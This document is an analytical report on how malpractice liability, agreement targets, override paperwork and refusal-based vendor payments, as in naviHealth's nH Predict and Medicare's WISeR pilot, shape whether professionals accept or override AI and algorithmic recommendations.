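For doctors, blame can mean a malpractice suit. In 2025 a team led from Brown University published an experiment in *NEJM AI* in which 1,334 US adults acted as jurors. They decided whether to side with a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer in the chest. The team randomly assigned participants to five versions of the story. The table gives the results for the brain bleed, from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*.

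| Version of the story | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The same, and jurors learned how often scans that the AI clears turn out to be abnormal | About a third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly three-quarters |
| The same, and jurors learned how often the AI's alarms are false | Fewer than without the error rate |

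The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but jurors were much harsher when an AI had caught it. The evidence that agreeing with the AI protects the radiologist is weaker. The drop from 56% to 50% when the AI also missed the bleed is small enough to be chance in an experiment of this size. Agreement clearly protected the radiologist only when jurors also saw the error rate.

These numbers mean that the legal risk of reporting a scan as normal depends on the AI's output. Compared with reading the scan without AI, the risk is higher if the AI flags a bleed, which gives an unsure radiologist more reason to report one. The risk is the same or lower if the AI clears the scan. Liability therefore gives radiologists an incentive to agree with the AI. Because jurors are punishing a missed bleed, liability probably does more to make radiologists accept false alarms than false reassurance.

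Michael Bernstein, the lead author, thinks jurors penalize disagreement because they believe AI is "magic", and that they become more sympathetic to the radiologist when they learn that it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the versions in which the AI found the bleed, but it is less convincing for those in which the AI missed it, because the radiologist hadn't contradicted the AI. In those versions, jurors may have reasoned that if software that rarely misses a bleed had missed this one, it must have been hard to see. If so, publishing error rates makes it safer both to disagree and to agree with the AI, and could either increase or decrease reliance overall.

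Much of the same team ran a follow-up with 282 people, using the same brain bleed, which the AI always caught. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it once without the AI and again after the AI flagged it. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after a double reading. The double-reading figure is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when there was no AI.

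The second reading didn't help the patient, because the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion twice, but it made the radiologist seem more careful. This suggests that jurors were punishing radiologists more for seeming to dismiss the AI than for disagreeing with it. A hospital could therefore remove much of the pressure to follow the AI by having radiologists record an opinion before they see its output. This would take extra reading time, and the second reading could become a formality. The experiment didn't test whether a double reading helps when the AI has missed the abnormality.

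Grayson Baird, a co-author of both experiments, says that the cost of disagreeing with AI is already "too high" and gives radiologists an incentive not to do it. He says this leads to needless scans that everyone pays for. He may be right, but neither experiment observed radiologists at work. Both asked laypeople what they would punish after reading a short story online, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating as a jury. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, and although lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind, a radiologist may have only a vague idea of what it would be. It is unclear how much these verdicts change the way radiologists read scans.

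### Treatment advice, and courts outside the United States

Experiments on treatment decisions give similar results. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), about 2,000 US adults read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or five times that dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same choice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 repeat of the experiment, also with US adults.

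| Dose given | AI's advice | Average rating, 2020 | Average rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 |

A doctor who rejected unusual advice from an AI and gave the standard dose did no better in the ratings than one who accepted it. For a given dose, a doctor who had followed the AI scored 1.22 points higher in 2020 than one who had gone against it. These results don't support legal scholars' warning that malpractice law would discourage doctors from taking unusual AI advice because the law favours standard care.

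By 2023 that advantage had shrunk to 0.42 points. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as its use became more common. The two surveys recruited people through different companies, so the drop may not reflect a real change in attitudes, but it still counts against assuming that the legal protection gets stronger every year.

Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. When the AI recommended standard care, these physicians rated a colleague who accepted the advice at 6.03 and one who rejected it at 5.31. The preference for following the AI therefore extends beyond American juries. However, the colleague who rejected the advice also departed from standard care, which must explain part of the lower rating.

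### Umpires under machine review

Tennis offers a rare chance to see how people change real decisions when a machine may publicly contradict them. From 2006, players at many professional tournaments could challenge an umpire's call. Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm, then showed on a big screen where the ball had landed. Umpires call the ball before they see Hawk-Eye's output, so it doesn't advise them. But a radiologist is in a similar position if a lawyer can later compare her report with what the AI found.

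*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024, last revised November 2026) compared 109 men's tennis matches from before players could challenge calls with 589 from afterwards. Hawk-Eye already recorded where balls landed in the earlier matches, so the researchers could identify mistaken calls in both sets. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. For balls up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

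The likely reason is that a mistaken "out" call causes more trouble. It stops the rally, so if Hawk-Eye reverses it, the chair umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, and the players may argue about that decision. Reversing a mistaken "in" call usually just settles the point. In matches with review, challenges overturned about 34% of mistaken "in" calls near the line and only 22% of mistaken "out" calls. Umpires still moved towards calling balls in, which suggests that they cared more about what happened after a reversal than about how often they were reversed.

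Within a match, umpires also tended to avoid repeating the kind of mistake that Hawk-Eye had just exposed, especially after a mistaken "out" call. Almog and colleagues can't say how much of this came from embarrassment, a wish to avoid disputes, or learning from the replay. Tournaments also did not adopt review at random, which weakens the before-and-after comparison. When the researchers included only tournaments observed both with and without review, the shift between the two kinds of error fell from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

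Across all balls within 100 mm of the line, umpires' error rate was slightly lower under review (by 1.1 percentage points, which could be chance). This overall rate does not show the change in calls closest to the line. Missing such a change matters more in medicine than in tennis. If fear of contradicting an AI led radiologists to miss fewer bleeds but order more needless scans, their accuracy might stay the same while the harm shifted from one group of patients to another.

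A study of baseball hints at how long such effects last. In 2026 Major League Baseball began letting players challenge ball and strike calls, with an automated system deciding each challenge. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,447 challenges, 54% of which succeeded. After a reversal, umpires adjusted their calls near the edge of the strike zone where they had erred, but the adjustment did not consistently last into the next game. Over the whole season, their calls moved closer to the automated zone than the earlier trend would predict. But the league introduced a new definition of the strike zone at the same time, so the challenge system may not have caused this shift.

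### When following the advice is an improvement

If most overrides are mistakes, pressure to follow the advice improves decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found this pattern of mistaken overrides among bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, but often overrode the recommendation. Their overrides raised the rate of pretrial misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with following the algorithm alone.

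The comparison holds each judge's release rate fixed, so a judge doesn't count as worse for releasing more people. The researchers estimated what detained defendants would have done if released by looking at similar defendants whom more lenient judges had let go. This works because cases were assigned to judges almost at random. They concluded that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. They also concluded that nearly 70% of the judges would have done better to choose at random.

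This seriously challenges McLaughlin and Spiess's argument that a penalty on overrides does harm. Their argument assumes that judges interpret what they know correctly, but most judges in this city did not, so for them more deference would not be over-reliance. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they put more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges looked at mental health, drug use and money.

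However, fear of blame is a poor way to get that improvement because it discourages good overrides as well as bad ones. The better judges were about as experienced as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, so a court could not easily identify and exempt them. The incentive also fails the test for a structural risk, since a judge who follows the tool to protect herself would keep following it if it got worse.

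*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines how judges respond to the pressure of competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards they went back to normal. Misconduct hardly changed, although it should have fallen if overrides are usually mistakes. This suggests that the extra deference served the judges more than the public. It doesn't prove that they were using the algorithm to avoid blame, because detention is the safer choice for a judge who is worried about voters, and she might have detained more people before an election even without a recommendation.

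### Judges who ignore the tool

Some recommendations have almost no effect. In the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Pennsylvania told its criminal courts to consult a new risk tool for sentencing. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other court officials and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. They called it "useless" and "a waste of time", and some didn't know they were supposed to use it.

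Distrust was only part of the reason judges dismissed the tool. Many worried about racial bias, and one said, "I was elected to be a judge, not a robot". But even judges who liked risk tools in general dismissed this one. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had removed the risk scores from what judges would see. For low- and high-risk defendants, judges now saw only a suggestion to order more information, usually a background report. In many counties the report contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant, and it could take 60 days, which some defendants would spend in jail.

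A Pennsylvania judge had little to gain by following the tool. It didn't recommend a sentence, so she couldn't point to it if her sentence later looked like a mistake. She could also safely ignore it when hardly anyone knew what it had recommended. In Kentucky, by contrast, the law named a specific decision, an officer raised it in every call, and a judge who disagreed had to give a reason. This comparison covers two states and two different kinds of decision, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a recommendation has to be visible and specific to shift blame.

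A lenient recommendation can make leniency safer for a judge, but even in Kentucky, judges were selective about which defendants got the benefit. Pruss notes that the state's risk tool did not ultimately increase total releases, and that it widened racial disparities because judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. This is compatible with Albright's results, which concern the first bail decision, not who eventually left jail.

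## Workloads, targets and rules inside organisations

Kentucky's judges could override a recommendation with a few spoken words. An employer can make overriding much harder, without ordering anyone to follow the AI, by shortening the time allowed for each case, measuring staff by how closely their decisions match the AI's output, or requiring an explanation only from those who disagree with it.

Unlike the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, these rules can deter even someone who is certain of her answer from overriding the AI, because she faces the same paperwork or missed target even when she is right.

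Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong decision by the clinician in the cost model does 100 units of harm to other people, and that she bears 20% of that whether she followed the AI or overrode it. If she faces no other burden, it is in her interest to override whenever she thinks the AI is more likely wrong than right. If every override also adds a burden of 10 units in extra work, it is in her interest only when she is more than 75% sure the AI is wrong. If the extra burden is 20 units, it is never in her interest, because signing a refusal she knows to be wrong would leave her no worse off. If she bore only 2% of the harm, a burden of 2 units would be enough to stop her from overriding. Small burdens therefore influence decisions most when other people bear almost all the harm.

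### Time per case

When software saves staff time, managers decide how to use it. The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, is introducing AI that finds country information for asylum caseworkers and summarises long interview transcripts. EIN, a British immigration-law information service, quotes the ministry's estimate that this could save up to an hour per case. Managers could let caseworkers spend that hour on harder files, or they could expect more decisions per week. If they expect more decisions, a caseworker who wants to read a whole transcript will no longer have time for it in her schedule.

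A claim can depend on a detail that a summary leaves out, even though the summaries don't recommend a decision. According to the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, 9% of the summaries in the pilot were so flawed that the Home Office removed them. If summaries in everyday use failed at that rate and checking each one took the full hour saved, a caseworker would spend about 11 hours for every flawed summary she found. The true figure is probably lower, because part of that hour comes from faster searches for country information and some flaws are obvious. Even so, few caseworkers would check every transcript unless their employer gave them time for it.

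Poland's job centres offer better evidence of what staff do when they are short of time. In 2014 the government introduced a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles using 24 pieces of data, some of which a clerk collected in an interview at a computer. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. The first profile was for people likely to find work quickly, and the second received most of the resources. The third was for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres had little to offer them. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

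Clerks could change the profile the computer proposed, but early statistics suggested they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* attributes this mainly to clerks not having time to consider the decision in detail, but also to their fear of repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned it.

The unemployed person had much less power to make trouble for the clerk. The law gave people no right to know how the system had profiled them or to challenge the result, although many complained through the ordinary administrative courts and procedures. A clerk therefore risked little by leaving a wrong profile in place, while correcting it took time she didn't have and made her personally responsible for the result.

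The labour ministry had created part of this problem by setting two conflicting aims. It described the system as advisory, with the final say left to staff, but it also wanted job centres to make more uniform decisions. Every override makes decisions less uniform, so a supervisor who took the second aim seriously had reason to discourage overrides.

Practice also varied between offices. In many areas the computer effectively made the decision, while in others clerks treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment. All of them used the same software, so it is hard to blame the low override rate on automation bias alone. *How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of the Polish system, likewise found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped how well staff could oversee it, whereas earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human thinking. Comparing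 offices can't isolate the cause, though, since those with more independent-minded clerks may also have had more staff or easier caseloads.

### Targets measured against the AI's output

A target can lead an organisation to judge its staff by how closely they agree with the AI. The best-known example is naviHealth, a company owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth. It manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within Medicare. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home.

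The health news outlet STAT obtained internal documents about how naviHealth used these estimates. According to an Ars Technica report on those documents, stored in the AI Incident Database, the company told its case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and narrowed the target to 1% in 2023. Case managers who missed it faced discipline or dismissal. One of them, Lynch, told STAT that the company had fired her for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork for her daily caseload.

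The Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, an entry summarising STAT's series, describes the 1% as an "overall target", which suggests an average over many patients. Applied to each patient, a 1% target would leave no room for judgement. In one case that STAT examined, the algorithm projected a stay of 16.6 days. One per cent of that is four hours, and no whole number of days falls within four hours of the projection.

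Applying the target to an average leaves only a little more room. Suppose a case manager has 50 patients, each with a projection of 16.6 days, or 830 days in total. The 1% margin gives her about eight extra days to share among them. One patient who needs nine more days would exceed that margin unless another left early. The case manager would then have to weigh one patient's recovery against another's, even though their cases are medically unrelated.

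Chance alone would also make the case manager miss the target often. Suppose the algorithm's projections are right on average, but individual patients' needs differ from them with a standard deviation of about six days (again an invented figure). If she let every patient stay exactly as long as necessary, her total would still exceed the projection by more than 1% about two times in five. She could avoid this only by moving patients' stays towards the projections, whatever the patients need.

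This incentive clearly fails the test for a structural risk. If the algorithm became less accurate, staff would have to match its worse projections just as closely. A target based on patient outcomes, such as how many returned to hospital, would at least give staff a reason to notice the change.

UnitedHealth rejects this account. Its spokesperson told Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, that the company does not use nH Predict to decide coverage and that it follows Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan when making those decisions. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the algorithm helps patients and nursing homes plan for discharge and that its predictions "are estimates only".

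One patient's records fit poorly with that description. Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters, found that naviHealth's assessments of whether a woman named Walter still qualified for care repeatedly mentioned the algorithm's prediction. Two days before payment was denied, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate in arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. The company's statement could still be true in a narrow sense if the criteria were the official ground for refusal and the estimate only influenced how staff applied them, but that distinction makes little difference to the patient.

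The *Amended Complaint* (2024) in *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a lawsuit filed in November 2023, alleges that the company deliberately limited its employees' discretion through the 1% target and disciplined or dismissed those who deviated from it. The lawsuit relies partly on STAT's findings, so it doesn't independently confirm them. In February 2025 the federal court in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to go ahead. The court did not decide whether the allegations were true.

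### Paperwork for disagreement

The Home Office's immigration enforcement tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), shows how a paperwork rule can favour accepting a tool's recommendations. IPIC searches the ministry's records and recommends the next action that staff should consider for a person, which an official then accepts or rejects. In November 2024 the *Guardian* reported, from training manuals released under freedom of information law, that officials who rejected a recommendation had to explain why in writing and tick boxes for the reasons, but didn't have to explain accepting one.

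The Home Office gave its account to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, during a dispute over how much of the manuals it had to publish. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) records the ministry's statements that "There are no targets on levels of accept and rejects" and that it encourages staff to reject recommendations they consider inappropriate. The ministry also said that IPIC applies fixed rules, is not trained on data, and suggests which cases to work on, not whether to grant an application or bail.

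By the ministry's account, accepting a recommendation also takes work, which complicates the complaint about paperwork. An official must still enter the action in the main casework system, and this may sometimes take longer than writing a short reason for a rejection. But entering an action moves the case forward, while explaining a rejection does not. Without figures for how long each takes, it is hard to say how strongly the rule favours acceptance.

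Asking officials to explain their overrides can also expose careless ones and show the people who maintain the rules where those rules go wrong. But managers learn only about mistaken overrides, because an official who accepts a bad recommendation leaves no explanation that someone can criticise.

In August 2025 the campaign group Privacy International asked the same regulator to act against IPIC and a second tool, which the ministry uses to review the electronic monitoring of migrants. Its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* says inconsistent guidance and "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The group argues that some of the resulting decisions may count as fully automated under data protection law, even though a person formally approves them. If the regulator agreed, the ministry would have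 to show that its staff really consider the recommendations, and the "reject" button would not be enough evidence of this.

The regulator had already accepted the ministry's description of the tool in 2024, but only while deciding whether the ministry could keep parts of some documents secret. It did not test how carefully officials review the tool's recommendations. The tool remains controversial, and *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) lists it among the AI systems that the Home Office is trying out or using.

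### What an override rate can show

A low override rate doesn't prove over-reliance, because it depends on three quantities: how often the AI is wrong, what share of its errors staff correct, and what share of its correct recommendations they override by mistake. In symbols,

override rate = *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *m*,

where *a* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of errors that staff correct and *m* the share of good recommendations that they wrongly reject. One number can't determine all three. The table gives invented results for 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, with an override rate of 1% in every row.

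| AI's errors | Errors corrected | Good advice overridden | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 190 |

The staff in the first row are excellent. Those in the second do harm whenever they intervene, and those in the third almost never catch an error. A high override rate would not show how good the staff are either. The bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied often overrode the algorithm, and most of them made decisions worse by doing so.

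Poland's rate of just under 1% is more suspicious because many job centres had a low opinion of the system. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% said the system should change. Poland's audit office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. When people think poorly of a tool but still almost never depart from it, an incentive is a more natural explanation than excessive trust. However, a job centre might also call profiling useless because it had no money for the help people were promised under their profiles, even if the profiles were accurate.

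The override rate may not capture all of the clerks' influence. The interview questions sounded open-ended, but clerks had to match each answer to a fixed list, such as 22 possible obstacles to finding work. A clerk who thought someone deserved a better profile could choose the answer that produced it and then accept the result. AlgorithmWatch reports that decisions were sometimes adjusted to suit the unemployed person, which is consistent with this, but it doesn't say how often or how. If this was common, clerks intervened in more than 1% of cases.

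The most useful additional evidence would come from having experienced staff decide a random sample of accepted cases again, without seeing the AI's recommendation or their colleague's decision. A low override rate would be reassuring if they found that 1% of the accepted recommendations were wrong, but 15% would be a sign of over-reliance, or at least of very weak checking. The Home Office says it checks random samples of IPIC's data and rules every year. Such checks can find faults in the tool, but an organisation also needs to know whether officials notice those faults.

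An employer can use other methods to find out why staff agree with the AI. It can ask them to record their own view before they see the recommendation, as some experiments do, or insert a few cases with known errors and count how many of the errors staff catch. It can also drop the requirement to explain overrides in some randomly chosen offices. If overrides rose from 1% to 5% in those offices, the requirement had been discouraging them, and a review of the extra overrides would show whether they helped patients or claimants.

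Appeals are easier to count but harder to interpret. People who appeal tend to have stronger cases, more help or more energy than those who don't, so a high success rate among them doesn't show how often decisions were wrong for everyone else. A low number of appeals can mean that decisions were right or that people were too ill to fight them.

### When employers require AI use

Some employers reward the use of AI itself. Shoosmiths, a British law firm, announced in April 2025 that it would add £1 million to its staff bonus pool if employees together entered one million prompts into Microsoft's Copilot assistant during the financial year. The behaviour such a bonus encourages matters because lawyers' judgements can lose a client a case or a lot of money.

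A target for using AI puts less pressure on people to follow its advice than naviHealth's target for agreeing with it. A lawyer who asks Copilot about a contract clause and rejects its answer adds as much to the million prompts as one who copies the answer into her advice. Staff also share the reward, so each person gains very little from any one prompt. The bonus might improve lawyers' judgement about when to trust Copilot, since people who never use it can't learn where it fails.

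The indirect effects are more harmful. Once the lawyer has Copilot's answer, accepting it usually takes less work than starting again, and Holstein and colleagues' model predicts that she will sometimes accept it even when she would have done better alone. The firm would also still need a million prompts if Copilot's legal answers got worse. Scoring each lawyer's use in individual appraisals would create a stronger incentive than a shared bonus, particularly if managers treated low use as resistance to change.

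### Reasons not to use AI

Concern about professional reputation can discourage reliance on AI. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 practising clinicians to read one of three randomly assigned descriptions of a doctor and rate the doctor's clinical skill from 1 to 7.

| How the doctor used generative AI | Average rating of clinical skill |
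|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.93 |
| To verify the doctor's own judgement | 4.99 |
| As the main tool for the decision | 3.79 |

The loss of more than two points is large on a seven-point scale. Using the AI only for verification recovered a little over half of it. The mock jurors who were more forgiving of a radiologist after a double reading similarly preferred doctors who think first and consult the AI afterwards.

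This penalty gives doctors a reason to check AI advice, but it also applied to a doctor who used AI to verify a decision, which might well improve care. It could also lead doctors to hide their use of AI, so that colleagues couldn't question the advice. The penalty probably matters less when the employer has built the tool into everyone's work. An insurer's clinician who processes the same queue as all her colleagues reveals nothing about herself by using the tool, unlike a doctor who chooses to consult a chatbot. The participants judged a stranger from a short description, so a doctor with an established reputation might lose less.

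Senior clinicians also have doubts about the organisation's choices. In *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren’t sold*, Dyrda (2026) reports that chief medical, nursing and medical information officers at major American health systems think investment in AI is outpacing strategic discipline, and that the gap is growing. Their concern has evidently not stopped the spending. A chief nursing officer may be able to delay a tool or demand a trial, but other executives often control the budget and may care more about the savings, especially if the vendor's fee depends on those savings.

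Some hospitals refuse particular uses of AI. In *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026), technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts, Reid Health in Indiana and other health systems explained in October 2026 which AI tools they were still unwilling to deploy. Refusing a tool protects staff more than letting them override it, because they never have to justify departing from its recommendations. It can also deprive patients of good advice if the hospital's main reason for refusing is that a failure would be embarrassing.

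The people who can refuse a tool before a hospital buys it are rarely the ones who will work with it. A chief information officer who doubts a product can turn it down. After the hospital installs a tool, a nurse who doubts it has to raise her doubts case by case, within the time, targets and paperwork her managers have set. If the hospital has also cut the staff who used to do the work, she may have nobody to pass a doubtful case to.

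## Payment tied to what the AI recommends

naviHealth's target pushed staff to match an algorithm's estimate, whether the estimate was high or low. A payment rule can favour one particular answer. If the company that supplies the AI advice earns money from a refusal and nothing from an approval, it has a reason to build software that recommends refusal and to want its own staff to agree.

CMS pays vendors this way in the Medicare pilot WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model. The pilot runs from 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for treatment directly. Until 2026, traditional Medicare required advance approval for only a short list of procedures, as Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. WISeR added more than a dozen,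 including steroid injections in the spine and electrical nerve stimulators. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for its records, has published applications from 66 companies. CMS chose six, one for each state.

### From request to payment

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes what happens when a doctor wants to give a patient one of these treatments.

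1. The doctor sends a request and the patient's records to the vendor, either directly or through the regional contractor that handles Medicare's bills. She can also treat the patient without asking, but then the contractor holds her bill until the vendor has reviewed the treatment.
2. The vendor dismisses requests that lack basic details or fall outside the pilot, without considering whether the patient needs the treatment.
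3. The vendor uses software and clinical staff to compare the remaining requests with Medicare's coverage rules. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.
4. If the request meets the rules, the vendor approves the treatment, and the approval lasts 120 days. If it doesn't, a clinician working for the vendor must review the request and confirm this before the vendor refuses.
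5. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and can ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty.
6. CMS calculates the vendor's payment for each quarter, after waiting at least 120 days for resubmissions.

Appealing is harder than resubmitting. The consultancy Blue & Co. points out that nobody can appeal a refused request, because Medicare hasn't yet denied a bill. The doctor first has to give the treatment anyway, bill Medicare and wait for the denial. If the doctor won't risk working unpaid, there is no denial for the patient to appeal.

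### What a refusal earns

An approval earns the vendor nothing. For a refusal that stands, the method that CMS has published amounts to

payment = averted spending × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality multiplier.

*Averted spending* is what Medicare would have paid for the treatment. After a refused request, CMS estimates this amount using the average it recently paid for such treatments in the same state, excluding the patient's share. The *discount* is the percentage of bills for that treatment that Medicare was already rejecting as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS subtracts it because the vendor didn't produce those savings.

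The *payment rate* is 25%. The *quality multiplier* depends on the share of available points the vendor earns for accuracy, timeliness and similar measures. It is 100% for a vendor with at least 85% of the points, 95% for one with 60% to 84%, and 90% for one below 60%.

Suppose the average treatment costs Medicare $1,000 and the discount is 10%. Under CMS's payment rate and multipliers, a vendor with the highest quality score then earns $1,000 × 0.9 × 0.25 = $225 for a refusal. A vendor with the lowest score earns $202.50.

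If the refusal was wrong, the vendor's payment depends on what the doctor and patient do next.

| After a wrongful refusal | The vendor keeps |
|---|---|
| Nobody resubmits or appeals | $225 |
| The doctor treats the patient, appeals and loses | $225 |
| The doctor treats the patient, appeals and wins | $0 (CMS takes back anything it has paid) |
| The doctor resubmits within 120 days and the vendor approves | $0 |
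| The doctor asks again after 120 days and the vendor approves | $225 |

The last row follows from CMS's definitions, which treat a request made after 120 days as a new one, so approving it doesn't cancel the earlier refusal.

A successful appeal takes away the vendor's gain but adds no fine, so the vendor ends up roughly where an approval would have left it, minus the cost of the extra work. This example assumes that a clinician's review costs $40, that an approval needs no review, that a refusal needs one, and that reversing it needs a second. A wrongful refusal then earns the vendor a net $185 if it stands and loses it $80 if it is reversed. Such refusals are profitable on average unless doctors get about 70% of them reversed.

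That threshold depends heavily on price. For a treatment that costs Medicare $200, the vendor would lose money if doctors reversed more than 6% of wrongful refusals. For a $5,000 treatment, the threshold is 93%. The rule therefore gives vendors a much stronger reason to refuse expensive treatments than cheap ones. According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, the vast majority of spending on the pilot's services goes to skin substitutes, an expensive category of treatment that doctors use to cover chronic wounds.

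The payment rule gives the vendor a reason to care about accuracy, but mainly about errors in the patient's favour. Suppose worse software replaced the current version, as in the test for a structural risk. If the new version wrongly approved more requests, the vendor would lose income at once and would want to fix it. If it wrongly refused more, the vendor would earn more, unless doctors contested most of the refusals or CMS noticed.

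### CMS's defence

CMS argues that its safeguards discourage improper refusals, first among them the rule that a clinician must confirm every refusal. Virtix Health, the vendor in Washington, likewise tells doctors that "technology does not issue denials".

How much protection this gives depends on the clinician's position. In the example above, her employer, the vendor, loses $225 when she overrides a recommended refusal. CMS's formula doesn't determine her own pay, so the loss may not affect her. But quotas or paperwork for overrides could push her towards refusal. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) reports that EFF has questioned whether the reviewers have enough time and authority to override the software.

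Figures from Texas offer limited evidence of what clinicians do in practice. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Cohere Health, the Texas vendor, approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review. If the physicians reviewed the same files that had failed on the first pass, they approved 22 out of every 38, or 58%, which would be strong evidence against rubber-stamping. But if the requesting doctors had sent in missing records in the meantime, the physicians were judging more complete requests than the software had seen, and their approvals would not count as overrides.

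The quality multiplier is a weak deterrent by itself. EFF objects that low scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. Suppose a vendor receives 1,000 requests, of which 200 fail Medicare's rules. If it refuses exactly those 200 and has a top quality score, it keeps $37,000 after paying its clinicians. If it also refuses 28 of the 800 valid requests, and nobody contests those refusals, it keeps slightly more than $37,000 even with the worst quality score. With so few errors, it might not get the worst score.

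CMS also points out that a vendor can earn only one payment per patient for a given treatment and has to cover the cost of every resubmission, which should encourage it to get the first answer right. But this incentive works only when the vendor expects the doctor to contest a refusal. If the doctor and patient accept the refusal, the vendor has no second review to pay for.

The stronger safeguards are outside the formula. CMS audits the vendors' decisions and can withhold payment or remove a vendor from the pilot. A vendor that fears losing a contract that could last six years has far more at stake than a tenth of its fee. But the threat is only as effective as the audits, which have to include enough uncontested refusals because resubmissions and appeals can't reveal those.

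CMS has also created an exemption that limits what vendors can earn from reliable doctors. A doctor who submits at least ten requests in an assessment period and gets 90% of them approved doesn't need approval for at least the next year. Vendors may lower the 90% threshold but may not raise it. However, the vendor's own decisions determine who qualifies, and two refusals out of ten requests are enough to disqualify a doctor. A vendor might still want to exempt doctors whose requests it nearly always approves, because it earns nothing from reviewing them.

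### Records from the first months

In September 2026, EFF released about 1,000 pages of CMS records from its lawsuit. Two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the pilot's first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Vendors missed the three-day deadline for a significant number of requests, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio wrote that patients were crying in pain while they waited.

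EFF (2026) released more than 800 further pages on 27 October. They include warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. Hanson describes these letters, and the table lists them alongside what is known about each vendor's decisions. WEDI (2025), a health information group, lists which vendor covers each state.

| State and vendor | Decisions | CMS's warning in early 2026 |
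|---|---|---|
| Arizona: Zyter | – | Had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients |
| New Jersey: Genzeon | – | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Ohio: Innovaccer | About 80% approved, by its own count | Online portal still closed after an extended deadline |
| Oklahoma: Humata Health | – | – |
| Texas: Cohere Health | 62% approved at first, 84% after physician review | – |
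| Washington: Virtix Health | More refused than approved in the first three months | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" |

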